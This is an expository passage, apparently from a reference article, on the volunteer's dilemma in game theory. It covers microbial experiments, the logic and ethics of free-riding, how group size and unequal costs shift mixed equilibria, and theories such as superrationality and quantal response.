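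MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010), in *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, measured the payoffs. Where there was no table sugar for the enzyme to digest, non-producers had a 4% advantage, which is an estimate of K. On table sugar, a population of producers grew about 20% faster than a population of non-producers. The group therefore gains from the enzyme, but a prisoner's dilemma would fit these two results just as well, because they don't measure what one producer gains among non-producers. In mixtures of the two strains in different proportions, producers did better when they were rare, and in well-mixed cultures the strains would balance at about 38% producers. In a linear prisoner's dilemma, non-producers would win at every proportion.

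MacLean and colleagues also found that the population grew largest when it contained both strains. The two-player snowdrift game predicts the largest population when every cell contributes, so they looked for an explanation in yeast metabolism. Archetti and Scheuring replied that a game with many players predicts the yeast result, because each extra contributor loses K and adds little. The yeast results count against the prisoner's dilemma, but they don't show that the shape of the benefit is the reason. According to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a producer captures about 1% of the sugar it releases before the rest drifts away, and this private share also helps producers when they are rare. *Genome-driven evolutionary game theory helps understand the rise of metabolic interdependencies* notes that the same yeast can be in a prisoner's dilemma, a snowdrift game or a game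 where producing is always the better choice, depending on the cost of the enzyme and the share of sugar a producer keeps.

The closest match to a threshold comes from *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that kills insects. After an insect swallows its spores, the bacteria must make enough toxin to break through the gut wall. In *Crystal toxins and the volunteer's dilemma in bacteria*, Patel, Raymond and colleagues (2019) argue that this is a volunteer's dilemma because the bacteria either get through or they don't, and toxin beyond the amount needed does nothing. They base this on how the toxin works, and they assume a steep curve in their model instead of measuring one. A single cell may also not make enough toxin, so the fallen tree may be a better comparison than the power cut.

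Uncertainty about the threshold can also turn a threshold game into a linear public goods game. Suppose the players think every threshold from 1 to n is equally likely. Each contribution then raises the chance of success by 1/n, so it is worth U/n on average to the person who makes it, however many others contribute. If K is greater than U/n, not contributing is the dominant strategy. To explain why people act as they do, researchers would need to find out what the players believe about the threshold, as well as where it is.

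With people, the payoffs are even harder to observe. Raihani and Bshary suggest, as one of several possible explanations, that people may help strangers in laboratory prisoner's dilemmas partly because their habits were shaped by situations with nonlinear benefits, where helping sometimes benefited the helper. Researchers could look for the difference by telling people how many others are contributing. A self-interested player would defect regardless of the number in a prisoner's dilemma, but would contribute in a volunteer's dilemma only if nobody else had. Even this test could mislead, because many people like to do their share when others do, and they would play a prisoner's dilemma as if it were a stag hunt.

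## Why free-riding is tempting: the argument and its limits

A household sitting in the dark has a respectable case for leaving the phone alone. In the volunteer's dilemma, as Guha (2020) puts it, "each individual may hope that someone else in the group will volunteer." Spelled out, the case is this:

1. I get the benefit whoever provides it.
2. My act matters only if nobody else acts.
3. Somebody else will probably act.
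4. Therefore I should hold back.

All three premises can be true while the conclusion is false, because the argument leaves out the sizes of U and K.

### The benefit comes to everyone

Because the benefit is a public good, it reaches everyone, whoever provides it. People may still care who provided it. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cullity describes two opposing motives. People want to earn the good opinion of others and of themselves, which is a reason to make the call. They also hate to be a "sucker", someone whose contributions let others ride free, and this aversion can take the form of shame, resentment or fear of derision.

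The volunteer's dilemma is hard on anyone with a strong aversion of this kind, since even its best outcome has one person doing the work for everybody else. Suppose that the time and trouble of calling lower a household's payoff by 6, and that the thought of forty-nine idle neighbours lowers it by a further 5. K is then 11, which is more than the 10 that the lights are worth. Although calling takes no more time or trouble than before, holding back is now dominant for this household, so it is no longer in a volunteer's dilemma.

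### An act that matters only sometimes

One call is enough by definition, so a call matters only if nobody else makes one. But a call that will probably change nothing can still be worth making if it might prevent serious harm, just as fire insurance can be worth buying even though the house probably won't burn down.

A similar argument does work in some larger groups. In *Kantian Free Riding* (2024), the philosopher Jan Willem Wieland imagines a thousand fishers who agree to clean a polluted lake that is too big for any one of them to make a difference. Each fisher's effort is wasted whatever the others do, whereas a household in a power cut has to guess whether its effort is needed.

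### How likely is likely enough?

Let x be the probability that no one else volunteers. A player who holds back gets U with probability 1 − x and otherwise gets 0, for an average of (1 − x)U. A volunteer gets U − K for certain. Holding back is therefore better when

(1 − x)U > U − K, which simplifies to x < K/U.

Free-riding is the better choice only if x, the chance that nobody else acts, is below the cost ratio K/U. Volunteering means losing K for certain to remove a risk x of losing U, so it is worthwhile when xU is more than K. If x equals K/U, the two choices are equally good.

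With U = 10 and K = 1, the threshold is 0.1, so a household should hold back only if it is more than 90% sure that somebody else will call. With K = 6 the threshold is 0.6, and it should hold back if it is more than 40% sure.

| Chance that somebody else calls | Average from holding back | Better choice if K = 1 (calling gives 9) | Better choice if K = 6 (calling gives 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 3 | Call | Call |
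| 50% | 5 | Call | Hold back |
| 85% | 8.5 | Call | Hold back |
| 95% | 9.5 | Hold back | Hold back |

So "somebody else will probably act" is the wrong premise for either version. When calling costs 1, a household can be 85% sure that someone else will call and still do better by calling. When calling costs 6, it can do better by not calling even if it thinks someone else is less likely than not to call. If "probably" means "more likely than not", the premise is enough to justify not calling only when K is at least half of U.

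The same comparison qualifies Diekmann's remark, in the original article, that the incentive to free-ride is greater than the incentive to provide the good. Free-riding brings the highest payoff in the game. But when K = 1, a household gains only 1 by holding back if somebody else calls, and gains 9 by calling if nobody else does, so the incentive to call is greater. When K = 6, the gains are 6 and 4, so the incentive to free-ride is greater.

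### Where the confidence comes from

A household can be 90% confident that someone else will call even if it thinks each neighbour is unlikely to. If each of the other forty-nine households has a 5% chance of calling, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one calls is about 92%.

That calculation depends on the neighbours deciding independently, but they are in the same position and may well be reasoning the same way. Suppose a household thinks there is a one in five chance that this reasoning has led all the others to wait. Then x is at least 0.2 however many neighbours there are, and when K is 1 the household should ring.

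The argument for free-riding fails if everyone accepts it. If all fifty households expect somebody else to call, nobody calls and their expectation is wrong. Each gets 0 when it could have had 9 by calling. A household that expects this should call. But if every household reasons this way, all fifty call, and any one of them could safely have not called. So neither "always call" nor "never call" is correct if every household adopts it.

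In a prisoner's dilemma, the argument for holding back still works when everyone follows it. If all four farmers in the irrigation game decline to contribute, they do badly, but none of them would have done better by contributing alone. On the dark street, every household misjudged its own interests, because any one of them could have fixed the problem alone and been better off.

It can still be rational for a particular household not to call. Someone who knows that the retired engineer at number 12 rings the company every time the lights flicker has good evidence that x is close to 0, and should not call. The rules of the game alone don't justify that confidence. If identical players have no such evidence, the only belief they can all hold without undermining it is that x equals K/U, as in the mixed equilibrium.

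### Many solutions and no way to choose

The game also has the pure-strategy equilibria described earlier, each with a single volunteer. If the street could settle on one of these, the free-rider's argument would be sound for all forty-nine households other than the volunteer, and each household would know whether it was the one that had to act.

All n of these equilibria are efficient, so none is better than another for the street as a whole, but each household would prefer that someone else call. In an encyclopedia entry, Cullity finds a similar mix of agreement and conflict in Thomas Hobbes's account of the state, in which everyone is better off with some sovereign than with none, but different people would do better under different sovereigns.

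Identical players have a further difficulty, even if they are all willing to call. Any reason for number 17 to call is equally a reason for number 18. If every household reasons correctly from the same facts, they should all make the same decision, which produces either no calls or fifty, rather than one. *Entanglement in the Quantum Volunteer's Dilemma* (2026), which goes on to study a quantum version of the game, describes the one-volunteer equilibria as "fragile in practice" because players have no way to coordinate. Diekmann and Przepiorka likewise think that players with equal costs can hardly reach such an equilibrium without communicating, and that a group may lose the benefit while its members wait for one another.

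If the households could draw lots to pick the caller, each would have a 1 in n chance of having to call and would get U − K/n on average. On a street of fifty, that is 9.98 when K is 1, compared with 9 for a household that simply calls. When K is 6, it is 9.88 compared with 4. Drawing lots would save each household nearly all of K, but the households would have to communicate, and the rules don't allow that.

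Past play might instead determine who volunteers. In *An evolutionary analysis of the volunteer's dilemma*, Myatt and Wallace model players who revise their choices from time to time. The players usually switch to the best response to the others' choices, but they sometimes don't, so play can drift from one volunteer to another. When players have different costs, Myatt and Wallace find that the long-run volunteer need not be the one with the lowest cost. A street could settle in this way on a caller whom nobody would have picked, and that caller would have no reason to stop, since the others have learned to do nothing.

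### The cautious choice

A player who doesn't want to guess what the neighbours will do can volunteer, which is the maximin choice, and be sure of U − K. This amounts to acting as though x were 1.

How sensible this caution is depends on the cost. When K is 1, the cautious household secures 9 and gives up at most the chance of 1 more. When K is 9, it secures 1 and gives up the chance of 9 more, even if somebody else is almost certain to act. A maximin player ignores how likely others are to act because it considers only the worst case.

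Another cautious rule is to avoid the choice that could be the bigger mistake. This rule also favours calling when K is 1, but it favours holding back when K is 6, because making a needless call then loses more than failing to make a needed one. Caution therefore clearly supports volunteering only when K is small.

Some theorists have nonetheless thought volunteering the rational choice at any cost below U. In John Harsanyi's theory of games (1977), players fall back on their maximin strategies when the equilibrium open to them gives them no more on average than those strategies guarantee. In this game the maximin strategy is to volunteer, and the mixed equilibrium gives players no more on average than volunteering does. The difficulty, as when all ten prisoners confessed, is that a household that knows its neighbours will all volunteer has a very good reason not to.

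### Is it unfair to hold back?

Suppose one household has rung the company and the other forty-nine have not. Any of the forty-nine can truthfully say that a second call would have cost 1 and helped nobody. A farmer in the irrigation game can't say this, because when he doesn't contribute, he saves 2 and deprives each of the other three of 8. They can complain that he has harmed them. Even on a bus, where one unpaid fare makes no visible difference, an extra fare could help lower everybody else's. The household that rang can't complain that the others harmed it, because its call costs 1 however many of them ring.

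Moral theories that judge an act by its own effects therefore do not easily explain what the forty-nine did wrong. Aaron Salomon's *What If Everyone Did That?* (2025) explains that act consequentialism, the view that one should always do whatever makes things go best, appears to recommend free-riding when a contribution would make no difference. The public good is the same either way, and one person is spared some trouble. Robert Nozick offered a different defence, based on consent. He imagined enthusiasts who set up a public address system to entertain a neighbourhood and then demand that the residents take turns as disc jockey. Nozick thought the residents could fairly refuse, because nobody can put others under an obligation by giving them benefits they did not ask for. His argument would also excuse the forty-nine, who never asked their neighbour to ring.

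The opposing view is that an act can be unfair without harming anyone. Cullity (1995), in *Moral Free Riding*, starts with a passenger who rides without a ticket on buses that run on trust. The service exists only because other passengers pay, and the fare-dodger claims an exemption that is possible only if they don't claim it too. Cullity thinks the same is true of some people who never asked for the benefit, such as a fisherman who refuses to help clean up a lake when everyone else who fishes there has agreed to.

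To meet objections like Nozick's, Cullity asks what would happen if people had to honour every demand of the same sort. On this test, if elves mend your shoes overnight, unasked, and leave a bill, you may fairly refuse to pay, because making everyone pay for unrequested services would make commerce so inefficient that practically everybody would be poorer. But the fisherman may not fairly refuse to contribute, since people would all gain if each had to make a fair sacrifice to save a livelihood they shared.

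Cullity's principle doesn't straightforwardly condemn the forty-nine, however. It applies to people who benefit from a scheme and fail to do what it requires of them, and no scheme requires every household to ring. If the street did adopt such a rule, forty-nine of the fifty calls would be useless. Cullity excuses people who are raising a legitimate moral objection to a scheme, such as wastefulness. The refusal must itself be a protest, so a household that couldn't be bothered to call can't use wastefulness as an excuse afterwards. But if the households had agreed to take turns, no calls would be wasted, and a household that let others take their turns and then skipped its own would be in the same position as the fare-dodger.

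Salomon's test asks what would happen if everyone in the same circumstances acted the same way. If the result would be disaster or the loss of an important public good, the person is making an exception of themselves. Holding back seems to fail this test, because the street would be dark if every household did it. But Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky had already pointed out a problem with tests of this kind. If every farmer became a dentist there would be a famine, yet a farmer who becomes a dentist does nothing wrong.

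Salomon replies that it depends on what the other farmers want. If most of them love farming, the new dentist takes nothing from them, but if they all want to leave, they can fairly ask why she should be the one who goes. The power cut is like the second case, because K is above 0 for every household, so each would rather someone else rang. If number 12 enjoyed ringing the company, leaving it to number 12 would be fair.

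This seems too strict. The street does best when only one of its fifty households calls, and it would be odd if the other forty-nine had behaved unfairly. Salomon does allow other considerations to outweigh unfairness, and the pointlessness of a second call might be one. Wieland deals with the problem more directly by comparing a fisher who shirks with someone who plays tennis on Sunday morning because the courts are empty then. Both rely on other people doing something different, but only the fisher is unfair. The tennis player takes account of what others prefer to do on a Sunday, while the fisher shirks whether or not the others would like to shirk too.

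On Wieland's account, a household is unfair if it means never to ring, however much its neighbours dislike doing so, but not if it holds back tonight and would take its share of the calls, though the two may behave identically on any given evening. Salomon, who discusses Wieland's view, thinks that an attitude like the first household's suggests a flaw of character but doesn't make the particular act unfair. Wieland's answer looks better for the volunteer's dilemma, because the best outcome requires most people to hold back, so holding back can't be wrong in itself.

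The argument so far assumes that somebody has called. A household deciding whether to call doesn't know that, and its uncertainty matters morally as well as for its self-interest. In the encyclopedia entry, Cullity considers whether free-riding is wrong because it risks harm, and answers that in a large group the expected harm from one person's free-riding is too small to matter. That may be right about bus fares, but in the volunteer's dilemma a single missing act can lose everyone the whole benefit. If there is an 8% chance that no one else will call, a household that holds back saves 1, while the other forty-nine lose an expected total of 39.

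A household that cared as much about each neighbour's lights as about its own would hold back only if x were below K/(nU). With fifty households and K = 1, that threshold is 1 in 500, compared with 1 in 10 for a household that cares only about itself. When x is between those figures, holding back leaves the household better off on average but the street worse off. This is a stronger objection to free-riding than the missing second call.

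The neighbours are not in a good position to complain of free-riding, though, if they were all betting that someone else would ring. When nobody rings, nobody is free-riding, and Cullity adds that there is apparently no unfairness either, so a group could bring about a catastrophe for all its members without any of them having wronged another. The survey experiments in *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas* (2010) found that people's judgements of a free-rider also depend strongly on how others behave. Someone who thinks free-riding is wrong because it is unfair will blame a household that did nothing while a neighbour rang, even though its inaction harmed nobody, whereas someone who looks only at consequences will blame the households on a street that stayed dark because nobody rang.

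## Group size and the symmetric equilibrium

Identical households have no obvious way to choose a single caller, so it makes sense to look for an equilibrium in which they all follow the same rule. Some theories of equilibrium selection, which try to predict which of several equilibria players will reach, require this. Diekmann points out that requiring the solution not to depend on how the players are numbered rules out every equilibrium with one designated caller. That leaves the equilibrium in which each household calls with the same probability. With two households and K = 1, that probability was 0.9. The general formula leads to the game's best-known prediction, that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteer.

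### Finding the probability

Suppose each of the other n − 1 players independently holds back with probability q, so all of them hold back with probability q^(n−1). A player who holds back gets U unless all the others do too, for an average of U(1 − q^(n−1)). A player who volunteers gets U − K for certain.

Players will mix only if the two choices pay the same:

U − K = U(1 − q^(n−1))

Cancelling U from both sides leaves K = U × q^(n−1), and therefore

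q = (K/U)^(1/(n−1))

Each player volunteers with probability p = 1 − q. There is only one such equilibrium, because q^(n−1) increases continuously from 0 to 1 as q does and so equals K/U exactly once. If players volunteered slightly more often than p, holding back would give a higher payoff, and if they volunteered slightly less often, volunteering would, so play tends to return to p.

Suppose the electricity company keeps callers on hold for a long time, so that K is 3 while U is still 10. With two households, q is 0.3 and each calls 70% of the time. With ten households, q is the ninth root of 0.3, about 0.87, and each calls about 13% of the time. With fifty, each calls 2.4% of the time. More surprisingly, the chance that nobody on the street calls rises with the number of households, from 9% with two to about 26% with ten and 29% with fifty.

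### The chance that nobody volunteers

The group fails when all n players hold back, which happens with probability q^n. Since q^(n−1) is K/U, this is q × K/U, or

(K/U)^(n/(n−1))

The exponent is 2 for two players, 10/9 for ten and 50/49 for fifty, and it falls towards 1 as the group grows. Because K/U is less than 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result. The probability of failure therefore rises with each extra player, approaching K/U but never reaching it. Archetti gives the example of animals that have spotted a predator, with K/U at 0.3. The probability that none of them gives the alarm is 9% in a pair, 26% in a group of ten and 29% in a group of fifty.

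| Players | Chance that each volunteers | Nobody volunteers | Exactly one volunteers | Average number of volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 70% | 9% | 42% | 1.40 |
| 3 | 45% | 16% | 41% | 1.36 |
| 5 | 26% | 22% | 39% | 1.30 |
| 10 | 13% | 26% | 38% | 1.25 |
| 50 | 2.4% | 29% | 36% | 1.21 |
| No limit | near 0 | 30% | 36% | 1.20 |

A longer street is more likely to stay dark. A household is willing to mix between calling and holding back only if the chance that none of its neighbours calls is exactly K/U, here 30%, however many neighbours it has. The street stays dark if that household holds back too, and each household is more likely to hold back on a longer street. The chance that nobody calls is therefore 30% of 30%, or 9%, with two households, and 98% of 30%, or about 29%, with fifty.

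As the group grows, the average number of volunteers, np, approaches ln(U/K), which is about 1.2 when K/U is 0.3. When many people each have a small independent chance of volunteering, the number who volunteer approximately follows a Poisson distribution, so if the average is m, the probability that nobody volunteers is e^(−m). For that probability to equal K/U, m must be ln(U/K).

The average number of calls can rise as the street gets longer. When K is 1, it rises from 1.8 with two households to about 2.3 on a very long street, yet the risk that nobody calls also rises, from 1% to nearly 10%. Two households that each call nine times in ten almost always make one or two calls between them. On a long street, the number of calls varies more from one power cut to the next, so it is more often zero even though the average is higher.

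Adding players raises the risk of failure most when the group is small. At a cost ratio of 0.3, going from two players to ten adds 17 percentage points to the risk, while going from ten to fifty adds only 3. Beyond that, the cost ratio matters far more than group size. In the classroom game, where a volunteer gives up four of the five points, twenty students following this equilibrium would all get nothing 79% of the time.

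According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), the two group-size predictions are fairly robust to changes in the game, but experiments support only the first, that individuals volunteer less often in larger groups.

### What the neighbours are worth

In the symmetric equilibrium, a player's expected payoff is U − K whether or not they volunteer and whatever the size of the group. A household with 49 neighbours therefore has the same expected payoff as a household with one neighbour or none.

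Compared with having the power restored without calling, a household loses K whenever it calls and U whenever nobody does. If each of n households calls with probability p and doesn't call with probability q, its average loss is Kp + Uq^n. In equilibrium Uq^n equals Kq, so the average loss is K(p + q), which is K for any group size. When U is 10 and K is 3, each of two households loses an average of 2.1 from calling and 0.9 from unreported outages. With fifty households, each loses only 0.07 from calling but 2.93 from unreported outages, so the saving on calls is exactly offset.

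Fifty households that each expect a payoff of 7 expect 350 in total, compared with 497 if exactly one of them had called. Diekmann showed that even when costs differ and everybody knows them, each player in a mixed equilibrium still expects exactly U minus their own K. When each household knows only its own cost, having neighbours can raise its expected payoff above that amount.

### Why these odds and no others?

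If the other nine households on a street of ten each call 13% of the time, the tenth gets 7 on average whether it calls, holds back, or chooses between the two at random with any odds. It has no reason to choose 13% over 50%. Diekmann showed that a player's expected payoff in the symmetric equilibrium doesn't depend on the player's own q, so game theorists call the equilibrium "weak". Each household has to call 13% of the time only to keep the others indifferent, and no household has any reason to want that.

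A household can also guarantee itself 7 by calling. Harsanyi's theory recommends calling for that reason, and he named such equilibria "unprofitable". Hargreaves Heap and Seven (2026) trace the argument through later game theory in *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests*. Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler leaned towards the cautious strategy in such games in 1972, and Aumann wrote in 1985 that "it is hard to see why the players would use their equilibrium strategies."

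Mixed equilibria are unprofitable in the two-player volunteer's dilemma and in games where one player's gain is always the other's loss. Diekmann cites Holler (1990), *The unprofitability of mixed-strategy equilibria in two-person games*, for the claim that they are always unprofitable when two players have two choices each, but the stag hunt described earlier is a counterexample. Its mixed equilibrium gives each hunter 4/3 on average, more than the 1 that hunting hare guarantees.

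Hargreaves Heap and Seven add that a cautious player needs to know only their own payoffs. A household that calls doesn't have to know how many neighbours it has, what their payoffs are, or whether they can calculate the equilibrium. Hargreaves Heap and Seven's main examples are games in which two cautious players each do better than two equilibrium players would. In the volunteer's dilemma, cautious players get U − K, the same as the expected payoff in equilibrium. In Morgan and Sefton's 2002 experiments on unprofitable games, subjects sometimes favoured the cautious strategy and sometimes the equilibrium one.

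Defenders of the equilibrium usually reply that it doesn't require anyone to randomise deliberately. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, their notes for a course at Princeton, discuss several interpretations of a mixed strategy. They accept that people sometimes randomise on purpose, as poker players do when they bluff, but say that the aim is usually to influence other players. That motive is missing here, because a household gains nothing by keeping its neighbours guessing and would much rather they were certain that it won't call.

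Another interpretation is that p is the share of people who always call, while the rest never do. For example, one person in eight might be a caller, and a group of ten might form at random. If the share of callers fell below its equilibrium value, callers would do better than the rest, and the behaviour might spread. Osborne and Rubinstein object that this interpretation needs an account of the evolutionary forces at work. It also fits strangers at a roadside better than neighbours, who would soon find out which of them always calls.

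A third reading, which goes back to Harsanyi, relies on small private differences between players. Suppose a call costs each of two households between 2.9 and 3.1, with every value equally likely, and each knows only its own cost. Each then does best to call if its cost is below about 3.04 and to hold back if it is above. Neither randomises, and almost every household has a definite reason for its choice, but an outsider would see each call about 70% of the time, as the original equilibrium predicts. *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* extends this approach to two-person games in which players differ privately in how likely they think it is that the opponent will find out their strategy.

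Finally, p may describe only what the neighbours believe about a household. Osborne and Rubinstein think this reading predicts very little, because either choice is a best response to those beliefs. It would also undermine the group-size result, since the table above would then show only how often households expect the street to stay dark, not how often it does. Private differences give the strongest defence of the equilibrium for this game, because people do differ a little in how much they mind making a phone call, and those differences barely change the predicted frequencies.

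### The best rule for everyone

Suppose that all the households must use the same probability, but that they can choose whichever one is best for them. Each then gets U(1 − q^n) − K(1 − q) on average. This is highest when K = nU × q^(n−1), which gives

q = (K/(nU))^(1/(n−1))

The formula for the best common rule differs from the equilibrium formula only in dividing K by n. In equilibrium, each household calls with the probability at which the chance of being the only caller is worth K to itself. Under the best common rule, each household also counts what its call would be worth to everyone else.

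With ten households and a cost ratio of 0.3, each household calls 13% of the time in the symmetric equilibrium, but the average payoff would be highest if each called 32% of the time. That change would cut the risk that nobody calls from 26% to 2% and raise the average payoff from 0.70U to 0.88U. Assigning one household to call would raise the average to 0.97U.

| Players | Failure in equilibrium | Failure under the best common rule | Average payoff in equilibrium | Average payoff under the best common rule | Average payoff with one assigned caller |
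|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9% | 2.3% | 0.70U | 0.72U | 0.85U |
| 10 | 26% | 2.0% | 0.70U | 0.88U | 0.97U |
| 50 | 29% | 0.5% | 0.70U | 0.96U | 0.99U |

When ten households on a street follow the best common rule, they make about three calls on average, and the extra calls reduce the chance that nobody calls. The table also shows two sources of loss. The gap between the last two columns is what the households lose because they can't coordinate, and the gap before it is what they lose because each looks after itself. Lack of coordination is the bigger problem for two households, but nearly all the loss for fifty comes from self-interest.

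The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter thought that self-interested people would follow the better rule if they were rational enough. He argued this in columns for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (Hofstadter, 1985), starting from the prisoner's dilemma. If reasoning leads to an answer, everyone who reasons well will reach it, just as two schoolchildren at opposite ends of the country will both find that 507 divided by 13 is 39, though neither influences the other. Players who know this about one another can rule out the outcomes in which they choose differently, so they need only ask which choice is best if everybody makes it. In the prisoner's dilemma, that choice is to cooperate. Hofstadter called such players "superrational" and stressed that they must also count on one another to reason this way.

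Sometimes everybody does best by choosing at random. In Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends in a telegram, but pays nothing if two or more of them do. Nobody wins if all twenty send one or if none do, so Hofstadter recommended that each send one with probability 1 in 20, which produces exactly one telegram a little over a third of the time. Ten superrational households in a power cut would also each call with some probability, but it would be 32% rather than 1 in 10, because a second telegram cancels the prize while a second phone call only wastes the caller's time.

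A household can do better by breaking the rule. If the other nine follow it, the chance that none of them calls is only 3%, so a household that holds back gets 0.97U on average, against 0.88U for following the rule and 0.70U for calling. Its gain exactly equals the combined loss of the other nine, so a single defector leaves the total unchanged. But if every household reasons this way, the rule breaks down and each gets 0.70U on average again.

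Hofstadter's answer is that a household planning to exploit the others has assumed that they won't have the same idea. If the households think alike, the reasoning that persuades one to hold back will persuade them all, and the street will be dark. Sidney Nagel, a friend on whom Hofstadter tried the argument, replied that his own choice would not affect anybody else's, so he might as well treat theirs as fixed and do the best he could for himself. Hofstadter agreed that there was no such effect. They disagreed over whether a player should take their own choice as evidence of what similar people are choosing, or should consider only what it will cause.

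Even if the players are certain to reach the same answer, it need not be 32%. Ten households could all conclude that they should call 13% of the time, which is the only shared probability at which none of them could gain by changing its own. To get 32%, Hofstadter also needs each player to choose as though for everybody, a step Nagel rejected.

Rolling a die adds a difficulty that the prisoner's dilemma doesn't have. Suppose a household's die comes up "call". The household knows that its roll didn't affect the others' rolls, and that calling would mean a certain loss of 3 to remove a 3% risk of losing 10. Hofstadter considered the equivalent complaint from someone whose die came up "don't send the telegram", and answered that anyone who ignores the die had never decided to abide by it. He suggested that weak-willed players imagine a button that rolls the die and irrevocably carries out the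 result. He may be right about what it means to make a decision, but households have no such button, and his answer gives them no reason to call.

Hofstadter also put a prisoner's dilemma to twenty friends chosen for their intelligence, with real money at stake, and hoped that most would cooperate. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. Unlike those cooperators, a household in the volunteer's dilemma loses nothing by adopting the better rule alone. If the other nine households are playing the equilibrium, every probability of calling gives the same expected payoff, so a household that calls 32% of the time still gets 0.70U, and it cuts the street's risk of failure from 26% to 20%. But if other households also start calling more often, not calling becomes more profitable.

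### Mistakes and pessimists

The rising risk of failure depends on players responding exactly to tiny differences in payoff. In *An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation*, Goeree and Holt (2005) instead modeled players who usually choose the better option but sometimes choose the worse one, especially when the difference is small. These worse choices may be mistakes or may reflect motives that an observer can't see. When every player volunteers with the same probability, and that probability is this kind of response to everyone else's, the result is a *quantal response equilibrium*.

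Goeree and Holt proved that, with any amount of noise in players' choices, the chance that nobody volunteers falls to zero as the group grows. Volunteering instead of holding back never lowers a player's payoff by more than K. If players make a mistake of that size 5% of the time, each of them volunteers at least 5% of the time however large the group is, and the chance that a hundred of them all hold back is less than 1%. In the exact equilibrium, p must instead shrink almost in inverse proportion to group size. With very little noise, the chance that nobody volunteers can still rise at first as the group grows, before it falls. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) later used this kind of noise to explain its laboratory results.

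Guha (2020), in *Revisiting the volunteer's dilemma*, reached a similar conclusion without assuming that players make mistakes. Many people dislike unknown odds more than known ones, which economists call *ambiguity aversion*. Guha assumes that some players have an extreme form of it, so they expect the worst of everybody else and always volunteer. The other players maximise their average payoff and know roughly how common these pessimists are. In small groups they sometimes volunteer, though less often than in the standard equilibrium, because a pessimist may do it for them. In larger groups they never volunteer. In Guha's example, which has a cost ratio of 0.1 and one pessimist for every five people, failure becomes slightly more likely as the group grows from two to four, then disappears in groups of five or more.

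That last figure is too optimistic, because Guha assumes that every group has a pessimist, when one per group is only the average. If each player has an independent one in five chance of being a pessimist, a third of all groups of five will have none. The other players will allow for this and volunteer just often enough to keep the group's risk of failure at the standard equilibrium level, which rises to about 8% in groups of eleven. Once groups reach twelve, the pessimists alone make it so likely that somebody will act that nobody else volunteers. The risk then falls, reaching about 1% with twenty players. So Guha's main result holds, but the turning point comes later and the risk never quite reaches zero.

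Guha also found that overestimating the number of pessimists is dangerous, and this still holds after the correction. If players believe that one person in five is a pessimist when the true figure is one in ten, a group of twelve will fail 28% of the time instead of 7%.

The number of such people is uncertain. Guha cites studies that put the share of people with "maximin preferences" at 5% to 53%, but several of those studies measured how people divide money, and someone who gives to the worst-off person in a group doesn't necessarily expect strangers to behave badly.

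Some people might instead always volunteer because they enjoy helping, which would also make failure rarer in large groups. Guha points out that they would stop always volunteering once the cost exceeded their enjoyment, whereas a pessimist would volunteer at any cost below U. If raising the cost K from 1 to 8 made large groups much more likely to fail, that would be evidence against pessimism as the explanation.

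## When players differ in cost or benefit

One neighbour may have a freezer full of food to save, and another may hate talking to call centres. Let player i have a benefit U_i and a cost K_i, with K_i between 0 and U_i, and suppose for now that everyone knows all these values. The game still has n equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers, because anyone who expects nobody else to act does better by acting. It may also have a mixed equilibrium, in which the player with the lowest cost relative to benefit is the least likely to volunteer.

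### The cheapest volunteer acts least

As in the symmetric equilibrium, volunteering and holding back must pay the same on average, so player i is willing to mix only if

the probability that all the others hold back = K_i/U_i

There is one such condition for each player. Multiplying both sides by q_i, player i's own probability of holding back, turns the left side into the probability that nobody volunteers at all, which is the same number for every player. Call it Q. Then

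q_i = Q ÷ (K_i/U_i)

so the lower a player's cost ratio, the more often that player holds back. Multiplying the n equations together shows that Q is the product of all the cost ratios, raised to the power 1/(n − 1).

Suppose the lights are worth 10 to each of three households, and calling costs the first two 5 and the third 4. The cost ratios are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Their product is 0.1, and Q, the probability that nobody calls, is the square root of that, about 0.32. The first two households each don't call about 63% of the time and the third about 79%, so the household with the lowest cost calls only 21% of the time, compared with 37% for each of its neighbours.

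This happens because each household's probability has to keep the others indifferent, not itself. If all three had costs of 5, each would call 29% of the time. A household whose cost drops to 4 would then prefer to call for certain, so it will mix only if the other two become more likely to call. Each of those two then has a neighbour who is more likely to call, and will keep mixing only if the household with the lower cost becomes less likely to call. With two players, each holds back with a probability equal to the other's ratio of cost to benefit.

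Diekmann, who derived this equilibrium in 1993, called the result very paradoxical and gave two examples. If three people see someone drowning in a lake and only one can swim, the non-swimmers are more likely to jump in than the swimmer. If a firm breaks a price cartel, the member that could punish it at the lowest cost is the least likely to do so. Kawagoe, Matsubae and colleagues, in *Asymmetric Volunteer's Dilemma Game*, point out that the equilibrium would at least explain the Good Samaritan, who faced a higher cost of helping an Israelite than the two Israelites who walked past.

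If the players are too unequal, they can't all mix. When two households have a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.5, all three can mix only if the third's ratio is above 0.25. Below that, the third would rather call for certain, because even if each neighbour calls half the time, the risk that neither calls is too high.

### Why theory favours the strongest player

Diekmann calls the player with the lowest cost ratio "strong" and the others "weak". Among the equilibria with one volunteer, the total cost to the street is lowest when the household with the lowest cost makes the call. That equilibrium also stands out, because only one household has a lower cost than the rest. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people who cannot communicate often coordinate on whatever is most conspicuous.

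John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten reached the same answer in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988). Part of their procedure is a test called *risk dominance*, which favours the equilibrium that is safer for players who are unsure what the others will do. Suppose two households have U = 10 and costs of 4 and 5. The strong household, whose cost is 4, should call unless it is more than 60% sure that its neighbour will, while the weak one should call unless it is more than 50% sure. Because the strong household should call under a wider range of beliefs, risk dominance selects the equilibrium in which it calls.

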